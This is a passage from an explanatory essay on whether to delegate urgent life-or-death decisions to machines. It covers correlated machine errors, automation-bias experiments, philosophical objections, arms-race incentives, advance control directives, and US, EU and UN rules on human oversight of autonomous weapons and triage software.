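An average error rate doesn't show whether the errors share a cause. Suppose 1,000 teams face this decision in a year. If they decide for themselves, about 300 will have bad outcomes, for many unrelated reasons. If the machine decides, about 150 will, but those may all have the same cause.

Suppose the machine fails on every case of one kind, which makes up 15% of the total, and on no others. If that share rises to 30%, the machine loses its advantage over the teams. At 60%, it gets 600 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. In a hospital, a new virus could cause such a shift. In a war, an enemy who discovered the fault would produce such cases on purpose. French and Lindsay list predictability and the risk of hacking as weaknesses of all programmed systems, and note that nobody can turn human troops against their own side by changing a few lines of code.

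Supporters of delegation can reply that a repeated fault, such as the racial bias found in the SOFA score, is easier to detect than 300 unrelated ones, and that one repair fixes it everywhere. This works when someone collects the results and there is time to learn from them. A fault in a system for launching nuclear weapons might appear only once, with no time afterward to learn from it.

Delegation can also weaken the group's own skill, so the 90% in the example may not last. French and Lindsay apply this worry to ethical judgement, using the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term "moral deskilling". They compare it with navigation by the stars, which the US Naval Academy stopped requiring and then restored because the fleet wanted officers who could manage without GPS and notice when it was wrong. If lack of practice lowered the group's accuracy from 90% to 75%, its result after ten minutes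 would fall from 70% to 55%. The group would have to rely on that weakened skill if somebody jammed the machine.

### Do people in a hurry catch the errors?

The two-minute check has to catch 27% of errors, and some real checkers have done little better or slightly worse. In a small 1992 NASA simulator study, which French and Lindsay describe, an electronic checklist advised crews to shut down engine 1 because of fire damage, although the ordinary gauges showed that engine 2 was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down engine 1, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one. Cockpit recordings showed that crews with the electronic checklist discussed less information before they acted.

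So a quarter of these crews resisted the wrong advice. In the worked example, a check that caught a quarter of the errors would give 84.75%, just below the result with no check. The students in Skitka's flight simulation resisted about 35% of the wrong instructions, and a check that caught that share would give 86.2%. Those experiments involved different people and tasks, so we can't use the figures to predict what a trauma team would do, but they make it unsafe to assume that a human check helps.

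People seem to check a machine's advice less well when they have less time. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. The shorter limit hurt performance with and without a decision aid, and participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. In Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people used automated advice to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions, and they caught a smaller share of the wrong advice with 12 seconds than with 25. For the pathologists, a countdown made the errors that followed wrong advice larger but no more frequent.

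Salatino and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each played a drone operator who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios an attack was clearly right, in others it was clearly wrong, and in the "moral" ones it would remove a threat to allied troops but put civilians or infrastructure at risk. Participants had 15 seconds in half of the rounds and 4 in the other half. They worked both with and without an AI system, which gave its recommendation after they had read the scenario. After each choice they saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

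Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios with a clear case for attacking, 2% of those with a clear case against, and 60% of the moral scenarios. Salatino and colleagues had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI, but scenario type is the only factor they report as affecting decisions. They don't report how often the AI was wrong or how often people followed it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether military staff catch a machine's errors, which is what a commander would most want to know.

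It does show that people felt less responsible with the AI and under the shorter deadline. Their average responsibility rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 with a 15-second deadline and 71 with a 4-second one. In the moral scenarios, the shorter deadline lowered the average from 74 to 70. These drops are small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. The sample was also smaller than it looks, since the published statistics imply that the analysis of attacks covered 28 people and the analysis of responsibility 34. If people who feel less responsible also check less carefully, even a small drop could matter, but the study didn't measure that.

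### What a better score leaves out

Even if the machine gets better results, with or without a check on its decisions, some philosophers would still object to letting it decide who dies.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. They imagine a racist who joins an army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. The war is just, and he obeys every rule and shoots only legitimate targets. Many people would still think it wrong to send him if somebody else could go, because he kills for the wrong reasons. An autonomous weapon has neither good nor bad reasons, and in this it resembles another of their characters, a sociopath who is unmoved by the harm he does.

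The best reply to the objection that machines act without reasons is that the people who use them can have good ones. A doctor who implants a defibrillator acts to save a life, though the device will later give shocks without any reasons of its own. A commander might likewise deploy a weapon to protect a town. Soldiers in a hurry act in a similar way. US Navy researchers found that experienced officers mostly act on recognition, so any moral reasoning often happened earlier, in training. If earlier reasoning is enough for the officer, it is hard to see why it could never be enough for a machine's designers. A defender of the objection can answer that the trained officer can still notice a reason to stop.

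In the worked example, acting on the objection by using the group instead of the machine leads to 15 fewer good outcomes in every 100 cases. Someone who thinks that motives matter has to decide how many of those 15 lives they would give up for that reason, and would find it hard to tell the families that motives justify losing all 15.

A second objection concerns the victim's dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in the 2010s that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth and therefore reduces the person it kills to data. Critics answer that artillery shells and landmines do not understand the worth of a life either. In 2019, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone, partly because people use the word in so many ways.

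The objection is more convincing if the insult is the lack of attention. If an officer really spent 20 seconds checking the case of a man on Lavender's list, to make sure he was male, the man got hardly more consideration from the officer than from the software. On this reading, Heyns's complaint applies to some decisions that people make, but not to a weapon that only shoots down missiles. It also applies to some decisions in hospitals. A family might feel degraded if a formula refused their father a ventilator and no doctor could explain why, although nobody thinks a defibrillator degrades the patient it is used to revive.

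Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the most general objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed that some psychiatrists took it seriously as a future treatment. He concluded that computers ought not to do tasks that call for wisdom and sympathy, such as judging people in court, even if they can.

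One difficulty with Weizenbaum's view that computers should not be given certain tasks is deciding which tasks those are. It would also be cruel to tell a bleeding patient that a worse decision is better because a human made it. The view makes most sense where people want to make the choice themselves as well as get it right. Citizens, for example, may reasonably want their own representatives to decide on a war even if software would choose more wisely. In a hospital, the person entitled to make the choice is usually the patient, who may refuse a treatment that every doctor and program recommends. So the view does not give the trauma team a reason to keep the decision for itself.

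### Who set the clock

In the worked example, each minute of delay takes away two points, and nobody can change that rate. Similarly, nobody chooses the pace of a heart attack, and the patient who bears the risk of a hasty error also benefits from the speed. A ship's crew facing a real incoming missile is in a similar position.

Other deadlines result from someone's decision. A commander who picks the day of an attack and the number of targets also determines how long her staff will have for each target. If she could wait without losing anything, the group's 90% in the example beats the machine's 85%, so delegating to the same machine is no longer justified.

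A commander may argue, sometimes correctly, that waiting would endanger her own soldiers, because a sudden strike on many targets can stop the enemy from firing back. But her side gets the benefit of speed, while the people who live near the targets bear most of the risk of error. She has to defend that trade-off openly, and she cannot do so by saying there was no time.

When people create an urgent danger themselves, using a machine can be justified for the sake of those in danger, but this does not justify creating the danger. Suppose someone races through a village and has no time to brake when a child steps into the road. If the car has automatic brakes, they should take over, because the child is safer that way. No court would accept the brakes as an excuse for the speed, and a planner who expects to need the machine can still slow down. The same applies to a hospital that leaves one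 nurse to answer 35 alerts and then buys software to act on them.

An arms race is harder to judge because no single side sets the pace. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on a revised US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the report, the doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon also expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", and its rivals can then cite that added speed as a reason for using AI in their own doctrines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used similar reasoning when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes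 him as telling troops that the pace of war was changing faster than "the process to support it".

Each side can judge its own position correctly, yet both can end up worse off. The table gives invented figures for the deaths one country should expect on its own side in a crisis. Its rival faces the same figures with the roles reversed.

| | The rival keeps human approval | The rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
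| The country keeps human approval | 100 | 300 |
| The country delegates | 60 | 200 |

The country loses fewer people if it delegates to machines, whatever its rival does. It loses 60 instead of 100 if the rival keeps people in charge, and 200 instead of 300 if the rival delegates. The rival reasons the same way, so both delegate and each loses 200, although each would have lost only 100 if both had kept people in charge. The extra deaths come from crises that machines escalate before anyone can stop them. Neither government can return to human control alone without putting its own people at greater risk. But each can seek an agreement to keep people in charge, and a government that cites the race as its reason for delegating has a duty at least to try.

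French and Lindsay doubt that speed is worth so much. Military planners often rely on John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), which encourages the belief that the side that decides faster wins. Critics think the loop fits dogfights but not fighting in cities, where people make decisions at many levels at once and a quick bad decision can be worse than a late good one. Being first with a technology also often brings little advantage. French and Lindsay note that China invented gunpowder in the ninth century but nobody used it very effectively until the thirteenth, in Egypt. They think the United States should study its rivals' AI for weaknesses rather than rush to field its own.

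If they are right, delegating saves fewer lives than the table suggests, and the dilemma may disappear. History supports their view for campaigns that last months or years, but it gives little reason to apply that view to a crew with a missile one minute away.

### A menu instead of an order

French and Lindsay propose a compromise in which AI generates options and people choose among them. The software should always present more than one, because "the moment AI offers just one option, it becomes the voice of authority". It can also supply neutral facts, for example that a car seems to belong to civilians and is not carrying a heavy load. It might remind troops that their rules forbid firing unless someone fires at them, and report that it has detected no incoming shots.

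One argument for having a program ask "are you sure?" draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks because an authority told them to. Participants found it easier to refuse when someone else questioned the orders. A reminder from a program might have a similar effect, though the questioners in Milgram's experiments were people, and crews might learn to click past a program that asks too often.

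Choosing from a menu takes time. Suppose the software in the worked example offers three options. The right one is among them 98% of the time, and the group then picks it 95% of the time, so the group decides correctly in about 93% of cases. That is better than either the group or the machine alone. But if comparing the options takes six minutes, and each minute lowers the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points, that chance drops to about 81%, and the machine alone would do better. Longer menus could be worse still. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, warn of "cognitive abundance overload", in which people face so many plausible options that they cannot decide. Their paper reviews other work and has no data of its own, so it does not establish how many options are too many.

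Option generation is therefore best suited to decisions that allow at least several minutes, such as planning an air strike. Even then, whoever ranks the options can remove the best one before anyone sees it, as in the example of the 300 plans for the launcher in the village.

French and Lindsay's main example also supports their proposal less well than they think. They write that Aegis misidentified the Iranian airliner and that nobody aboard the Vincennes disagreed with the computer. According to the official inquiry, the crew made the mistake, and one officer questioned it. People were already making the decision, so leaving it to them would not have saved the passengers. The other half of the proposal might have helped, since a neutral announcement that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted the false report that it was descending.

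### Signing the order beforehand

When there is no time to choose from a list of options, people can still decide in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before sending out a system that will act too fast, or for too long, for anyone to supervise. The idea comes from advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

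The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation, together with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow the simulation down for a machine that reacts in milliseconds, so that people could follow each step, and speed it up for a submarine drone that does almost nothing for weeks, so that its supervisors stayed awake. The signed document would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in and the missions it may carry out. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the machine must keep. Devitt argues that if using a weapon is justified, somebody should have written down why and signed it. She does not claim that this process makes any particular weapon acceptable.

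This answers part of the problem of responsibility, because the person who signs has had time to learn how the machine behaves and the power to restrict what it does. The value of the signature depends on that preparation. In Devitt's view, a commander who saw only part of the evidence would not truly have made the decision, just as a misinformed patient has not truly consented.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical model is weak. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a large body of evidence fails to link them to better results. Illness near the end of life changes quickly, and patients cannot foresee the combinations of symptoms and treatments they will face. She thinks machines may be easier to plan for because designers can restrict what they do. But war is not obviously more predictable than dying. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation,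 such as whether civilians are nearby or the radio works, combine in 1,024 ways. A team that spent five minutes on each combination would need about 85 hours. Twenty facts combine in more than a million ways, which would take the same team about ten years of working around the clock. In practice the team would have to write general rules, which fit badly in cases it didn't foresee. Devitt asks, for example, whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission should reveal its position to help people on a stranded ship.

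Planning also cannot remove the moral difference between a patient deciding what will happen to her own body and a commander deciding what will happen to other people's. Devitt replies that the commander takes risks too, since she could face legal consequences or lasting distress. That is true, but it doesn't mean that the people the weapon may hit have consented. A closer medical comparison would be a hospital that wrote directives for its patients without asking them.

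Machines already act on decisions that people made in advance, though those people usually don't describe them that way. The designers of ACAS X made such a decision when they set the penalty for a needless order, and so did the people who wrote Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles. Devitt's proposal would also require a named officer to understand these decisions and approve them for a particular mission. If someone had been required to approve Patriot's criteria for use in Kuwait, they might have asked which anti-radiation missiles Iraq owned.

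### What the rules require

The rules for weapons rely heavily on the word "appropriate". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases sets a minimum time for a decision or a share of errors that the human must catch, so a lawyer could call 20 seconds appropriate.

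The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects such as missiles. This roughly separates urgency imposed by an enemy from urgency created by a commander, which is sensible, but an exemption for self-defence also needs good criteria for recognising an attack. When the Patriot hit the Tornado, its crew thought they were defending themselves against a missile.

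The directive may be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and ordered yearly reviews after that. It calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it as needed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has endorsed a draft law that would repeat the phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

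The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine describes a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for the trauma team, that is a move from advice to veto. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the official's account can both be accurate, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

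The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and attack targets once someone has activated it, so software that only draws up targets may not count. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to include software that combines sensor data and chooses what to strike. A system like Maven might then need the same kind of testing and review as a missile, even if an officer approved every strike.

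The European Union's AI Act is more specific about the human overseer. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software for emergency patient triage. Providers must build these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the machine. For remote face recognition, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The Act doesn't require a second opinion for emergency triage, where getting one might take too long. A stop button can also give the overseer no real control, like the trauma team's ten-second veto. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not yet apply.

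The EU AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes. Article 14 will require human oversight of a triage program in a civilian hospital in Lyon, but not of one that an army builds only for its own field hospitals, although mistakes there could harm patients just as much.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and it does not cover the software that warns of an attack or advises on a response. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning could depend on that software almost as much as the Patriot crew depended on theirs. The effect of deadlines in Payne's war games suggests that the software's advice needs limits too.

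No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Countries have discussed specific rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that a group of government experts had already identified the elements such a protocol would need.

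In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN committee to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a UN conference ended on 21 November by giving experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and limits on the rest.

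The Greek news site InfoCom reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The American government says its rivals' AI is one reason it may need fully autonomous weapons, yet it opposed the quickest route to rules that would bind those rivals. It could argue that Russia would break a treaty and the United States would not, and a treaty without inspections would give it little protection against Russian violations.

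The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. Some observers and former military officials therefore suggest preparing to negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s. Most countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel never did.
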